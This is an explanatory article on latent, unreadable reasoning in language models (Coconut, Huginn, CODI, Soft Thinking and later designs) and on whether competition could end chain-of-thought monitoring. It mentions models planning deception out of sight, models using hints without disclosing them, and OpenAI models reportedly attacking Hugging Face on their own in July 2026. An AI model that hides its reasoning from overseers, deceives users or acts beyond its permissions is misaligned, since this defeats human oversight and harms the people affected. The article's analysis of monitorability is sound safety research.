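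The third loss would be evidence that outsiders can understand. A journalist or a legislator can read a sentence in which a model plans to deceive someone, but would have to take an expert's word for what a vector means. Hobbhahn thought it would be much scarier to hear from a developer who admitted not understanding a very capable model's reasoning than from one who could read it. He wanted companies to disclose that reasoning had become unreadable as soon as they noticed. Outsiders already had limited access. OpenAI did not show the full reasoning of o1 or o3, so Hobbhahn had to assume it was legible.

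Beth Barnes runs METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. She later warned in a podcast interview, *The most important graph in AI right now*, that people had begun to take for granted that models reasoned poorly "except for out loud in English", and that this might soon change.

### The worry as an argument

Put together, the posts and the scenario amount to an argument with four premises:

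1. Latent reasoning will work better than written reasoning on tasks that matter to AI companies.
2. If one company gains an advantage from it, its competitors will adopt it too.
3. Nobody will be able to read the vectors well enough to tell what a model intends.
4. No other form of oversight will be ready that does the job as well as reading text.

If all four are true, the people overseeing the most capable models will lose one of their best ways of knowing what those models are trying to do.

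The worry also rests on an unstated assumption that latent reasoning would replace text. The blogger nostalgebraist questioned this in a comment on Arike's post. GPT-4 can presumably solve some problems in one pass that GPT-3.5 could solve only by writing out steps, but people gave GPT-4 harder problems rather than having it write less. A model with latent reasoning might likewise write as much as before and achieve more. Arike replied that, among models of similar ability, the safest would still be the one that can do least in a single pass, because it has the least room to form a deceptive plan out of sight. OpenAI's Astra, which reportedly runs some of its layers more than once, still writes a chain of thought, so the two seem able to coexist for now.

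Coconut gives little support to the idea that latent reasoning works better. Its gains on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters were small, and longer chains of thoughts did not help. Huginn is better evidence. Arike noted that it clearly beat a counterpart without the repeated layers on grade-school mathematics and on the science questions of the ARC challenge set. However, Huginn did worse than the best of the similar-sized models its developers tested. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a company can also spend the extra computation on a bigger transformer, so beating the counterpart is not enough to show that latent reasoning works better.

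Whether competitors would follow depends partly on how large the advantage is. Arike believed that even the less safety-conscious companies cared a good deal about reading their models' reasoning and would give it up only for a clear gain in performance. Astra is the most important later evidence on this point, although its reported design is much more limited than the one in *AI 2027*.

*Reflections on Neuralese*, a forum post from spring 2025, made the most detailed case that people would not be able to read the vectors. It argued that a vector is more useful than a token only if it carries information that choosing a token would discard, and that converting the vector into the nearest words would discard the same information.

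Translation from context, which Andreas and colleagues had tried with their simple programs, has a different weakness. Suppose a user asks a model for secure code. One vector might mean that the model will write it faithfully, and another that it will deceive the user. Both vectors arose from the same request, so a translator that recovers the request would translate them the same way. The method was designed for programs that cooperate, but an overseer also has to allow for models that don't cooperate.

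Evidence from small models is more encouraging. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues could tell from Coconut's hidden states that it had usually settled on an answer at the start. But the puzzles they used gave the model no incentive to hide anything, and the vocabulary of possible answers was tiny. *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?* argues that extremely capable models might be easier to interpret if they reasoned in vectors rather than text. When it appeared, the best public latent reasoning models were about the size of GPT-2 and did only narrow tasks, so no one could test the claim on extremely capable ones.

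The last premise compares other methods with reading text, and text turned out to be less reliable than o1's admirers had hoped. In 2025 Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions for its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. A replacement for text therefore doesn't need to be as good as it first appeared, and losing text would do less harm. It would still be a loss even if researchers learned to read vectors well. *Reflections on Neuralese* argues that tools good enough to read vectors would probably also improve people's understanding of models that reason in words, and overseers of those models would have the words as well.

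## Would competition push companies to give up readable reasoning?

AI companies would have a reason to switch to latent reasoning if it gave them a better model for the same money, or a similar model for less. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* presents six arguments for expecting a switch and seven against, collected over a year of asking people whether they expected one, but reaches no confident conclusion. Most of the arguments concern efficiency, and most have a reasonable reply.

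### How much a word can carry

One argument for switching is that a token carries far less information than a hidden state. Choosing one of 100,000 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. A model would have to write about 3,900 tokens to match that capacity. *AI 2027* gives a more cautious estimate, that vectors could transmit over 1,000 times more information than tokens.

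These figures are maximums. A token conveys 17 bits only if all 100,000 tokens were equally likely beforehand. A token the model had already given a probability of 50% conveys 1 bit, and one at 99% conveys about 0.01. Vectors probably fall much further short of their maximum. Engineers can often round the numbers inside a model to 8 bits with little effect on its output, and one commenter on *13 Arguments* noted that hidden states are highly redundant in practice.

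The model may also not need the information it discards when it picks a word. *13 Arguments* suggests that a vocabulary may already divide the possible vectors in the ways that matter, and that early layers may work better if they don't have to handle everything the last layer worked out. Its writer still shared the researcher Eric Drexler's doubt that tokens representing "mouth noises" would be the best language for machines that can use rich vectors.

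The comparison also leaves out most of the information a transformer stores. In a comment on Arike's post, nostalgebraist pointed out that a model builds large vectors at every token it writes and keeps them, so later passes can look up far more than the token's 17 bits. But only the token can carry a result from the last layer back to the first. A written chain also grows with the problem. If a task has 500 intermediate results, the model can write them all down and look them up later, whereas a model that loops its layers at one position has to fit its results into a vector of fixed size. nostalgebraist was not very sure of this argument, and it applies less to Coconut, which adds a new position for every thought.

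### Filler words and thoughts without words

Biddulph noted in *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* that much of a written chain of thought is filler. A company can reduce this waste without giving up text. One commenter on *13 Arguments* pointed out that language compresses well, so a model can merge several steps into one and still reason in words. A reader of Arike's post proposed having each forward pass produce several English tokens instead of one.

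Inception Labs' Mercury models speed up text generation in another way, by drafting a whole answer at once and then revising it. They can produce over 1,000 tokens a second on Nvidia's H100 chips. Arike worried less about such models than about Coconut because they produce text at every revision, but thought the models could more easily fill their early tokens with after-the-fact justifications.

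Other thoughts may not fit into words at all. Biddulph noted that people can correct a misspelled sentence at a glance without being able to explain how. *13 Arguments* quotes Albert Einstein, who said that he thought in signs and images and that words did not seem to play any role. Some people report having no inner monologue. In a 2015 study of 11 patients, Langland-Hassan and colleagues found no correlation between impaired inner speech and performance on tests of attention and executive function, although they measured inner speech only with a silent rhyming task. The brain-imaging studies that Meta's researchers cited also suggest that some thinking does not depend on words.

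This evidence suggests that human reasoning doesn't depend on language. But a language model already does all its calculation in vectors, so a company has to decide whether the model should write anything down between passes. Even people who think in images use paper for long problems. *13 Arguments* adds that most people can't help thinking in words, and would probably lose a bluffing game more often if their opponents could read their inner monologue. Words may also make reasoning more reliable, because a small error in a vector can carry over into the next vector and grow, whereas picking a word discards any error too small to change the choice.

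### The cost of training in sequence

The main technical objection to latent reasoning is that it loses the parallel training that made transformers successful, because each pass needs a vector from the one before. Arike used simple functions to show why the steps can't be combined. If *f*(*x*) = *ax* and *g*(*x*) = *bx*, a computer can multiply *a* by *b* in advance and apply both functions at once. If *f*(*x*) = sin *x* and *g*(*x*) = *x*², it has to compute *g*(*x*) before it can start on *f*. Passing a hidden state through a transformer's layers is like the second case. Mamba, a recurrent design that trains efficiently, updates its state with steps that can be combined as in the first case, which is also why it can't do long chains of hidden computation.

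Companies also have to train on text, because the internet is full of reasoning people wrote out in words and no similar collection of vectors exists. However it reasons, a useful model must produce essays, emails and code. *13 Arguments* points out that a model has to translate its concepts if they are far from human language, and gains less from avoiding words if they are close to it.

The growth of reinforcement learning weakens the objection about parallel training. According to *13 Arguments*, companies until recently used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for later training, but xAI's announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply that the company had used about the same amount for each. Reinforcement learning is already largely sequential, so recurrence slows it less than it slows pretraining.

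How much this helps depends on when the company introduces the vectors. Suppose they make pretraining ten times as expensive but don't change the cost of reinforcement learning. If pretraining originally cost 100 times as much as reinforcement learning, the total rises to 9.9 times the original. If the two stages cost the same, it rises to 5.5 times. A company would do better to pretrain an ordinary transformer and add vectors afterwards, as Meta's researchers did with Coconut. Pretraining could then still run in parallel, and a large reinforcement-learning stage would give the model plenty of practice with vectors.

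That route has difficulties too. An ordinary model can learn from all the tokens in a finished attempt in parallel, but if errors have to flow back through a chain of vectors, learning becomes sequential too. Arike noted that complex proofs would need far more passes than Coconut used on grade-school mathematics. Turing Post's *Latent Reasoning* also notes that reinforcement learning makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable, but a continuous hidden state doesn't come with a probability that training could raise.

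Recurrent models may be better than ordinary transformers at identifying which steps of a long attempt helped. A commenter on *13 Arguments* thought they would be, and the post's writer agreed that their training updates would be more precise. But the writer also cited work by Wang and colleagues suggesting that simple methods could make ordinary transformers much better at this.

Deep recurrent models are also slow. Training runs rarely last more than six months, because companies want to use the latest chips and methods. If recurrence doubles the time needed to process a batch of text, a company can process only half as many batches in that time. Larger batches can make up for this, but beyond a certain size they help much less. Users would wait longer too. A 100-layer model that runs through its layers ten times per token must compute 1,000 layers in sequence to produce each one, so to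 answer as fast as a model that runs through them once, it must use a tenth as many tokens.

### A larger transformer for the same money

A model that can reason in both vectors and words can do everything a model limited to words can. *13 Arguments* treats this as a reason to switch, since vectors must win in the limit. nostalgebraist agreed that recurrence has benefits but asked when, if ever, a company should put additional computation into it rather than into a larger transformer. The company could also let its existing model write more tokens. nostalgebraist saw little evidence in the Coconut and Huginn papers of how either would compare with ordinary transformers given the same computation.

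Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, answered part of this question for looped layers, though not for continuous thoughts. They trained 116 small models, each of which ran every token through 20 layers. The ordinary models had 20 different layers. In the looped models, a middle block of 8, 4 or 2 layers ran 2, 4 or 8 times. The researchers then estimated how large an ordinary model would have to be to predict text equally well after training on the same amount of data:

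effective size = *N*ₒₙ꜀ₑ + *r*^φ × *N*ₗₒₒₚ

Here *N*ₒₙ꜀ₑ is the number of parameters the model uses once per token, *N*ₗₒₒₚ is the number in the looped block, and *r* is how many times the block runs. Running a block again would be as good as adding a new one if φ were 1, and would add nothing if φ were 0. The researchers measured 0.46, so four runs of one block were worth about 4^0.46 = 1.9 different blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary model with 1 billion. On that evidence, a company with a fixed amount of training compute should choose the larger ordinary model.

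Better designs may change this. When Schwethelm and colleagues added parallel channels that carry information between loops, φ rose to 0.65, and models with two loops matched or beat ordinary ones at some training budgets. φ may also not capture what matters most for reasoning. They found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models on mathematical word problems, and they cite an earlier comparison in which looped models did worse on factual knowledge but about as well or better on reasoning tests. All the models in their own study were tiny by commercial standards.

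Looping looks better if memory is scarcer than computation. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) compared looped and ordinary models with the same number of parameters and the same training data, but let the looped models use more computation. With 1.3 billion parameters, the looped model scored higher than the ordinary one and reached up to 87.5% of the quality of a transformer twice its size. This fits Hashim's explanation that looping is commercially valuable because it gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

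Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that looping can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, at a time when many businesses are complaining about the cost of the best models. Any saving has to come from using a smaller model or writing fewer tokens, because running one block four times takes as much computation as running four blocks once.

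Looped models also avoid some of the objections to recurrence. They repeat layers at the same position without waiting for the previous position's final result, so they can still train on a whole text at once. According to a comment on *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, adding layers to an ordinary model slows all of its pretraining and fixes its depth for good, while a developer can train a looped model with few loops and add more later, hoping that it still works with little or no further training. For a company that wants more hidden computation, looping is therefore an easier first step than continuous thoughts, and OpenAI reportedly chose a limited form of it for Astra.

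### What a company would lose

Readable reasoning helps companies in their ordinary work. When a model ignores an instruction, engineers can read its reasoning to find out why and then change the prompt or the training. In a reply to a comment, the *13 Arguments* writer called this one of the stronger reasons to expect companies to keep text, because researchers can see from it what their models do badly and what to train them on next. Companies also train models on the text. In OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", for example, models learn from written examples of reasoning about safety rules.

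Another commenter suggested that a model could read its own chain of thought, insert a correction where it went wrong, continue from there, and learn from the new version if the result improved. The post's writer thought latent reasoning models might eventually learn to reflect on their hidden states, but that this could be much harder than reflecting on text.

Companies also need to explain what their models have done. In July 2026 several OpenAI models, acting on their own, attacked the company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened. A company that sells AI agents to businesses has a commercial interest in being able to work out what its agents did.

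Customers benefit less from readable reasoning when a company hides the full text from them, as OpenAI did with o1 and o3. Companies also have a stronger commercial reason to avoid replacing text completely than to avoid gradually relying on it less. If a model still writes out most of its reasoning, its developer can debug it much as before, even if the model does somewhat more unwritten reasoning in each pass.

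### The race between companies

A company that switches to latent-space reasoning keeps the extra profit but shares the harm from lost oversight with its competitors and the public. Suppose two companies use readable reasoning. If only one switches, it takes 3 units of profit from the other. Each switch also costs each company 1 unit, because it raises the risk of a serious AI accident that would damage the whole industry. The table shows the result for one company.

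| | Rival keeps text | Rival switches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Company keeps text | 0 | −4 |
| Company switches | +2 | −2 |

Whatever its rival does, the company is 2 units better off if it switches. The same is true for its rival, so both switch and each loses 2 units. But if readable reasoning is worth more than 2 units to each company for debugging and explaining its models, neither will want to switch, even without an agreement.

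The table also leaves out the effects on the public. One commenter on *13 Arguments* put the chance of failing to align advanced AI at 40% to 60%, and thought it would rise to 60% to 80% without readable reasoning. These are one person's rough guesses, but if they are even roughly right, the harm to everyone else would far exceed any company's profit from switching.

IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes this as a coordination problem, in which everyone might benefit if developers kept monitorable designs, but individual developers might abandon them for fear of falling behind. It notes that latent reasoning could create this pressure just by offering comparable performance at lower cost. How much coordination is needed depends on what IAPS calls the "monitorability tax", the overall cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable, compared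 with the benefits to society. If the tax is small, voluntary agreements may be enough.

People who expect a race tend to think that companies would give up readable reasoning if keeping it put them at a large disadvantage. One commenter on *13 Arguments* pointed out that even Anthropic builds frontier models, and predicted that every company would adopt latent reasoning if it proved meaningfully better, once they had dealt with the immediate problems in its behaviour. The post's writer also doubted that companies would keep readable reasoning for long if latent-reasoning models were much more capable, but took some hope from the joint statement on monitorability by Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

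When the post appeared, a prediction market gave a 47% chance that the first AIs to transform society would reason mainly in text. Another market's forecast for the first public release of a model with neuralese recurrence was October 2027.

A race could also start by mistake, because companies don't usually know how their rivals' models work. News of Astra's looped layers came from an anonymous source. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to "prevent a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting (quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*). A company that would prefer to keep its models reasoning in text, provided its competitors did the same, might switch because of a false rumour that they had stopped.

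The change could also come in small steps. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried more about the precedent Astra set than about Astra itself. They feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow their models' reasoning.

The reader of Biddulph's post who worked with people developing similar methods also changed their mind about whether anyone should hold back alone. At first, this reader thought avoiding a single technique was hopeless because the people willing to do it were too few and too poorly coordinated to make a difference. The reader thought these people would do better to work together on something larger, such as limits on computing power, but admitted that this view came from about 15 minutes of vague thought.

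A few months later, the reader had moved towards a simpler rule. People who are unsure how such a problem will turn out should at least avoid making it worse themselves, and shouldn't develop latent reasoning because of a complicated argument that restraint is useless. This rule makes more sense while the gains from latent reasoning are small or unproven, because a company that holds back gives up little. If the gains became large, a company that held back alone would give up much more, and the reader's original doubt about coordination would matter again.

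## How far did latent reasoning get in 2025 and 2026?

After Coconut, some groups kept trying to replace written reasoning with vectors or tokens that mean nothing to a human reader. This mostly made reasoning shorter rather than better. Other groups kept the written reasoning and gave the model more hidden computation for each word. That brought small gains in accuracy, and many of the new designs of 2026 took this approach.

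### Running the same layers again

Looped transformers, which repeat some of their layers for each token, are also called recurrent-depth models. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built the first large language model of this kind, Huginn. Two layers, the prelude *P*, turn the text into vectors. A block of four layers, *R*, then runs *r* times, and two last layers, the coda *C*, turn the result into probabilities for the next token:

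*e* = *P*(text)

*s*₀ = random numbers

*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁), for *i* = 1 to *r*

next-token probabilities = *C*(*s*ᵣ)

The block receives *e* again on every loop so that the result depends on the text, not the random starting point. With 32 loops, Huginn's eight layers do the sequential work of 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers.

During training, the researchers drew the number of loops at random, averaging about 32 but usually lower and occasionally much higher. Huginn therefore learned to work at many loop counts, and a user can choose one when running it. The model can also stop looping once another loop barely changes the next-token probabilities. Under that rule, Huginn took about 3.5 more loops per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

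Geiping and colleagues saved memory by sending training errors back through only the last eight loops. Arike thought this made pretraining unlikely to teach the model to form complex hidden plans, though a developer could send errors further back in later training.

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and trained on 795 billion tokens, using as many as 4,096 processors of the Frontier supercomputer. Two earlier attempts to train it failed. In one, the model's hidden states became the same for every token. In the other, the model learned not to use the loops, so it predicted text equally well with 1 or 32 of them.

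Looping clearly helped in the successful run. Huginn's accuracy on the ARC challenge set of science questions rose from 23.0% with 4 loops, which is no better than guessing, to 32.5% with 8 and 38.2% with 32. On GSM8K, it solved none of the problems with one loop and 34.8% with 32. Looping helped less on questions that depend on stored facts. When the researchers gave Huginn a relevant fact with each question in one science test, its score rose from 38.2% to 49.2%, which suggests that it was better at using information than at recalling it.

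These gains took a lot of computation. Geiping and colleagues trained a twin of Huginn that ran the block only once, and after 180 billion tokens it solved 1.8% of GSM8K, compared with Huginn's 9.0%. But the twin used far less computation per token. The researchers estimated that training Huginn took nearly as much computation per token as training an ordinary transformer with 32 billion parameters. With the same total computation, a developer could have trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3.6 trillion tokens. OLMo 2, an ordinary open model of that size, trained on 4 trillion and solved 61.9% of GSM8K. Its developers used better data, and Huginn's could do only one full run, so the design doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the comparison gives no reason to prefer looping when computation is scarce, and controlled experiments by Schwethelm and colleagues later suggested the same.

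Huginn still writes text, and its loops seem to work alongside written reasoning. Its GSM8K score rose from 24.9% to 34.8% when the prompt included eight worked solutions. In a comment on Arike's post, nostalgebraist noted that this gain was bigger than that of any ordinary model in the paper, and that it grew with more loops. But nostalgebraist was wary of concluding much from this. Arike found the ordinary models' results odd, since the larger OLMo models hardly benefited from written reasoning.

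Looping slows a model down and can also increase its memory use. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that a standard implementation stores separate attention data for every loop. Geiping and colleagues reduced the memory needed by letting Huginn overwrite its stored data after every four loops, which did not lower its score on a conversation test.

Some later models loop much less. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Inkling 2 Mini, from Thinking Machines Lab, as running its middle layers three times per token. The paper also cites an October 2025 looped language model with a learned gate that controls when looping stops, and evidence that a few loops with full error correction can beat many loops with partial correction for the same training compute. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly loops some of its layers too, but a week after the release, *GPT-6 Astra,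 Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still listed this among the "architecture rumors".

Running a model's layers in a loop a few times doesn't necessarily make it more opaque than its predecessors. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research give the example of a company that replaces a 120-layer model with a 60-layer model run twice, which leaves the opaque serial depth about the same. They worry more that the company could then increase the number of loops, because even doubling the depth would match years of depth growth in ordinary models.

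### Copying a teacher that writes

In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) kept Coconut's continuous thoughts but changed how the model was trained. They blamed Coconut's weak arithmetic on its gradual curriculum, because mistakes from forgetting at one stage carried over into the next. They replaced the curriculum with a single stage in which one model learns two tasks together. It learns to write out the steps and the answer as the teacher, and to produce six continuous thoughts and then the answer as the student.

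The training loss has three parts:

*L* = α*L*(teacher) + β*L*(student) + γ*L*(match)

The first two measure how well the model predicts the text in each task. The third compares the teacher's and student's hidden states at the colon in "The answer is:", averages the differences across all layers, and pulls the student's states towards the teacher's. The written steps influence the answer by shifting the hidden states at that point, so a student that reaches the same states should give the same answer. Shen and colleagues left the last written step out of the training data. Otherwise the teacher could have copied the result from that step, and the teacher's hidden states would have contained less of the reasoning.

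With GPT-2, CODI solved 43.7% of GSM8K, nearly matching the 44.1% for written reasoning and beating Coconut's 34.1%. It ran about 2.7 times as fast as written reasoning when the written solutions were bare equations, and 5.9 times as fast when they were full sentences. It also did slightly better than written reasoning on three other sets of arithmetic problems it had not trained on.

On Llama 3.2-1B, a newer and larger model, CODI scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written reasoning, and it also did worse on the other three sets. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the results don't suggest that the method improves with size. CODI produces no text between the question and the answer. Its training target also applies only at the point before the answer, so it doesn't require individual thoughts to correspond to written steps.

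### The proof that a thought can hold several paths

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proved that continuous thoughts can allow a parallel search, as Hao and colleagues had suggested. The proof uses a problem with the same form as a ProsQA puzzle, with points and one-way links in place of categories and rules.

Suppose the network has *n* points, and any two connected points are at most *D* links apart. Zhu and colleagues showed that a transformer with two layers can solve the problem in *D* continuous thoughts. Each thought is a superposition of the points reached so far, like the average of Alex's four categories. In the best earlier result for transformers that have a fixed number of layers and write out their steps, the number of steps grows with *n*². With 23 points, *D* is at most 22, while *n*² is 529.

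That comparison is weaker than it looks because the *n*² figure comes from the best method anyone had proved to work, and a shorter written solution may exist. An ordinary transformer can also solve the problem without intermediate steps if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the network's size.

The proof also requires very wide vectors. It assumes that the embeddings of all tokens are at right angles to each other, and that every vector has room for three such sets of embeddings. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need vectors of more than 300,000 numbers, whereas Huginn's have 5,280. Directions that are only nearly at right angles might be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

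A two-layer model with continuous thoughts beat a 12-layer model that wrote out its steps in experiments. The training examples showed only the best route, yet the thoughts came to represent several. *Emergence of Superposition* offers an explanation based on a simplified model. During training, the model learns to give more weight to links that continue from its current position, but this extra weight stays below a limit, so the model never puts all its weight on one route. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found this kind of search over several routes only in small models trained from scratch, so the theory may not apply to the models companies use.

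### Blending words

Soft Thinking, one of the "token superpositions" that Sheffield and colleagues count as opaque, tries to get a similar effect from an existing model without training it. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, skip the choice of a word during reasoning and feed back a weighted average of word embeddings:

next input = Σ P(token *k*) × embedding(*k*)

If the model gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4, its next input is 0.6 times the vector for "add" plus 0.4 times the vector for "multiply". Before averaging the vectors, the method drops unlikely tokens. When the model has been confident about its next token for several steps in a row, the method ends the reasoning and the model writes its answer in ordinary words.

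Blending avoids a problem with Coconut. In models with more than about 7 billion parameters, the final hidden states and the input embeddings usually have different formats, because developers train the two ends of the model separately. Zhang and colleagues argue that feeding hidden states straight back creates a mismatch that is hard to fix even with extensive retraining. A blend of embeddings stays close to what the first layer already handles. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) says this is why models can use blends without training, but adds that it also limits what a blend can express.

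Zhang and colleagues tested the method on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, far larger than any in the Coconut or CODI experiments. For QwQ-32B, the average score on four tests of mathematics and science rose from 83.8% to 86.3%, and correct solutions were 11.6% shorter. The biggest gain was on the 2024 AIME, from 76.9% to 83.3%. However, the same model scored 80.0% when it wrote the most probable word each time, and on a test of only 30 problems, the difference between that and 83.3% is one problem.

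*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) examined the inner workings of several models and found that they relied mainly on the most probable token in each blend and largely ignored the rest. This contradicted Zhang and colleagues' view that the blends let a model explore several lines of reasoning at once. Adding randomness to the blends improved results on eight benchmarks, so the plain version was not making full use of the format.

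How much a reader would lose depends partly on how much the model uses the less probable words in each blend. Every blended step adds to opaque depth as Sheffield and colleagues define it, and QwQ-32B took about 10,600 steps on the AIME problems it solved. But someone can still list the most probable word at each step, and Zhang and colleagues found the resulting text highly readable. If the model mostly follows those words, the list is probably a fairly good record of its reasoning. The record would become less accurate if training taught models to use the other words.

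### Tokens without meanings

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) went back to discrete tokens but removed their meaning. Their method, abstract chain of thought, adds 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary. Before answering, the model writes a string of up to 128 of these tokens, such as "C AE F A BB D". The researchers, who work at IBM, wanted to save money, since written reasoning is long and companies pay for every token.

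The new tokens start with random embeddings, so the model first has to learn to use them. The researchers gave it a question, a written solution, a string of abstract tokens and the answer. They kept the model from using the written solution directly when it produced the answer, so anything useful in the solution had to pass through the hidden states at the abstract tokens. They then removed the written solution and trained the model to produce the abstract tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of this, they used reinforcement learning to reward strings that led to good answers. Reinforcement learning without the earlier stages left the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B slightly below its original score.

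With the full method, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, using 144 tokens per problem. With written reasoning, it scored 92.6% using 1,671 tokens. The abstract version did slightly better than written reasoning on a test of following instructions and on questions that combine several facts. Shuffling the abstract tokens lowered the MATH-500 score by about eight points, to roughly the original model's score, so the order of the tokens matters.

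Ramji and colleagues switched off the models' built-in "thinking mode" to keep the comparison controlled, so the written baseline was below the best these models could do. Much of the score also didn't depend on the abstract tokens, since Qwen3-8B reached 85.8% after training on questions and answers with no reasoning.

On harder problems, the model returned to written reasoning. It used an average of 3,438 tokens on the 2025 AIME. At most 128 of those could come from the abstract string, so over 3,300 were in its response, where it can use ordinary words. It scored 24.4%, compared with 25.6% for written reasoning that took 9,343 tokens. So on these problems, the method may have shortened the written reasoning more than it replaced it.

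A monitor can't read the abstract tokens, but Ramji and colleagues suggest that auditors could study them. A small fixed vocabulary might well be easier to study than free vectors.

### Feeding back the word and the vector

In August 2026, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, proposed a model that writes its reasoning and also passes its hidden state on. It chooses a word as usual, then combines that word's embedding, *e*, with the last hidden state, *h*:

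next input = (*W*₁*h*) × σ(*W*₂*e*)

*W*₁ and *W*₂ are learned matrices, and σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1. The hidden state supplies the content, and the word determines how much of each number is kept. This adds less than 1% to the computation for each token.

The design also avoids most of the sequential computation in training that had been the main technical objection to latent reasoning. Wang and colleagues run the model over a whole text in the ordinary way and keep the final hidden state at every position. They then shift these states one position to the right, combine them with the words, and run the model again. Each pass handles all positions in parallel. With two passes, the model learns to use one step of feedback, and with three, it learns to use two steps.

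The researchers trained the model normally for the first 75% of pretraining and used extra passes only in the last quarter. When every batch in that quarter used two passes, the model became unstable if feedback continued for longer than in training. Using three passes for 3% of the batches fixed this, and the model then stayed stable for 1,000 passes. The whole run took 1.28 times as much compute as ordinary pretraining on the same text. Another version, with three passes throughout the last quarter, took 1.5 times as much.

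That second version, with 1 billion parameters and 400 billion training tokens, took as much computation to pretrain as an ordinary model would need for 600 billion tokens. After further training to follow instructions, it beat an ordinary model trained on 1 trillion tokens on GSM8K (73.1% to 70.1%), MATH-500 (49.0% to 47.4%) and one coding test (42.3% to 41.9%), but lost on another (48.8% to 50.0%). The margins are small, and these figures use the better of two prompt-processing methods for each test. Still, among these designs, this is the clearest case of hidden feedback beating ordinary written reasoning without more training computation.

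Before instruction tuning, the model often wrote shorter solutions when it could use the feedback, as if it were keeping some intermediate results in its vectors. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect the example solutions, which came from ordinary written reasoning, taught the model to write everything out again. They suggest that training the model on its own solutions might keep them short, which would leave a monitor less to read.

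Even if the text stays the same length, the vectors give information a second route from the last layer back to the first. The model has 24 layers, so over a solution of 420 tokens, about the average in one of the tests, a result can pass through some 10,000 layers without ever appearing in words. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count the design as deeply opaque despite the readable text beside the vectors. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that the design makes chain-of-thought monitoring harder, and propose tools that read the hidden states directly.

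Xiong and colleagues extended the idea in December 2026. They first tested which layer's output was most useful to feed back, and found that it was not the last layer's in either of the two models they tried. The last layer specialises in predicting the next word, which the model is about to receive anyway. In their design, each layer can use its own output and the outputs of all deeper layers from the previous position. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on 17 tests from 45.1% to 47.0%, and it improved predictions more than Wang and colleagues' design at all three model sizes they tried.

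A smaller version predicted text as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.38 times as many tokens. But the design uses two passes in the last quarter of pretraining, so training takes roughly 1.25 times as much computation. That leaves a modest net gain of about 10%. Xiong and colleagues list seven other designs from 2026 that pass hidden states from one token to the next, including Recycler, from the Chinese company ByteDance.

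### How the designs compare with written reasoning

The table compares each design with a model that reasons or predicts text in the ordinary way. Huginn is compared with OLMo 2, which took about as much computation to train. The other designs are compared with an ordinary version of the same model, or with one of the same size trained on the same number of tokens.

| Design | Model | Test | New design | Ordinary | Readable text that remains |
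|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Coconut | GPT-2 | GSM8K | 34.1% | 42.9% | Answer only |
| CODI | GPT-2 | GSM8K | 43.7% | 44.1% | Answer only |
| CODI | Llama 3.2-1B | GSM8K | 55.6% | 61.6% | Answer only |
| Huginn | 3.5B, looped | GSM8K | 34.8% | 61.9% | All written steps |
| Soft Thinking | QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 83.3% | 76.9% | Likeliest word at each step |
| Abstract chain of thought | Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 90.8% | 92.6% | Response only |
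| Full-bandwidth transformer | 1B | MATH-500 | 49.0% | 46.4% | All written steps |
| Attention latent feedback | 4B | 17 tests | 47.0% | 45.1% | All written text |

CODI and abstract chain of thought perform nearly as well as written reasoning while using much less computation per answer, which would appeal to a company with high running costs. The results don't show that either method would outperform written reasoning with the same amount of computation, because both limit the length of the hidden reasoning. Longer written reasoning solves harder problems, but neither paper shows that longer hidden reasoning would too. Both methods also need written solutions to learn from, so someone still has to produce readable reasoning first.

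The feedback designs take fewer resources to train, but their models are tiny by commercial standards. The largest models in any of these experiments have 70 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues used them for Soft Thinking, which involves no new training. The tests are also mostly easy for current models. In 2025, QwQ-32B solved 96.7% of GSM8K with ordinary written reasoning.

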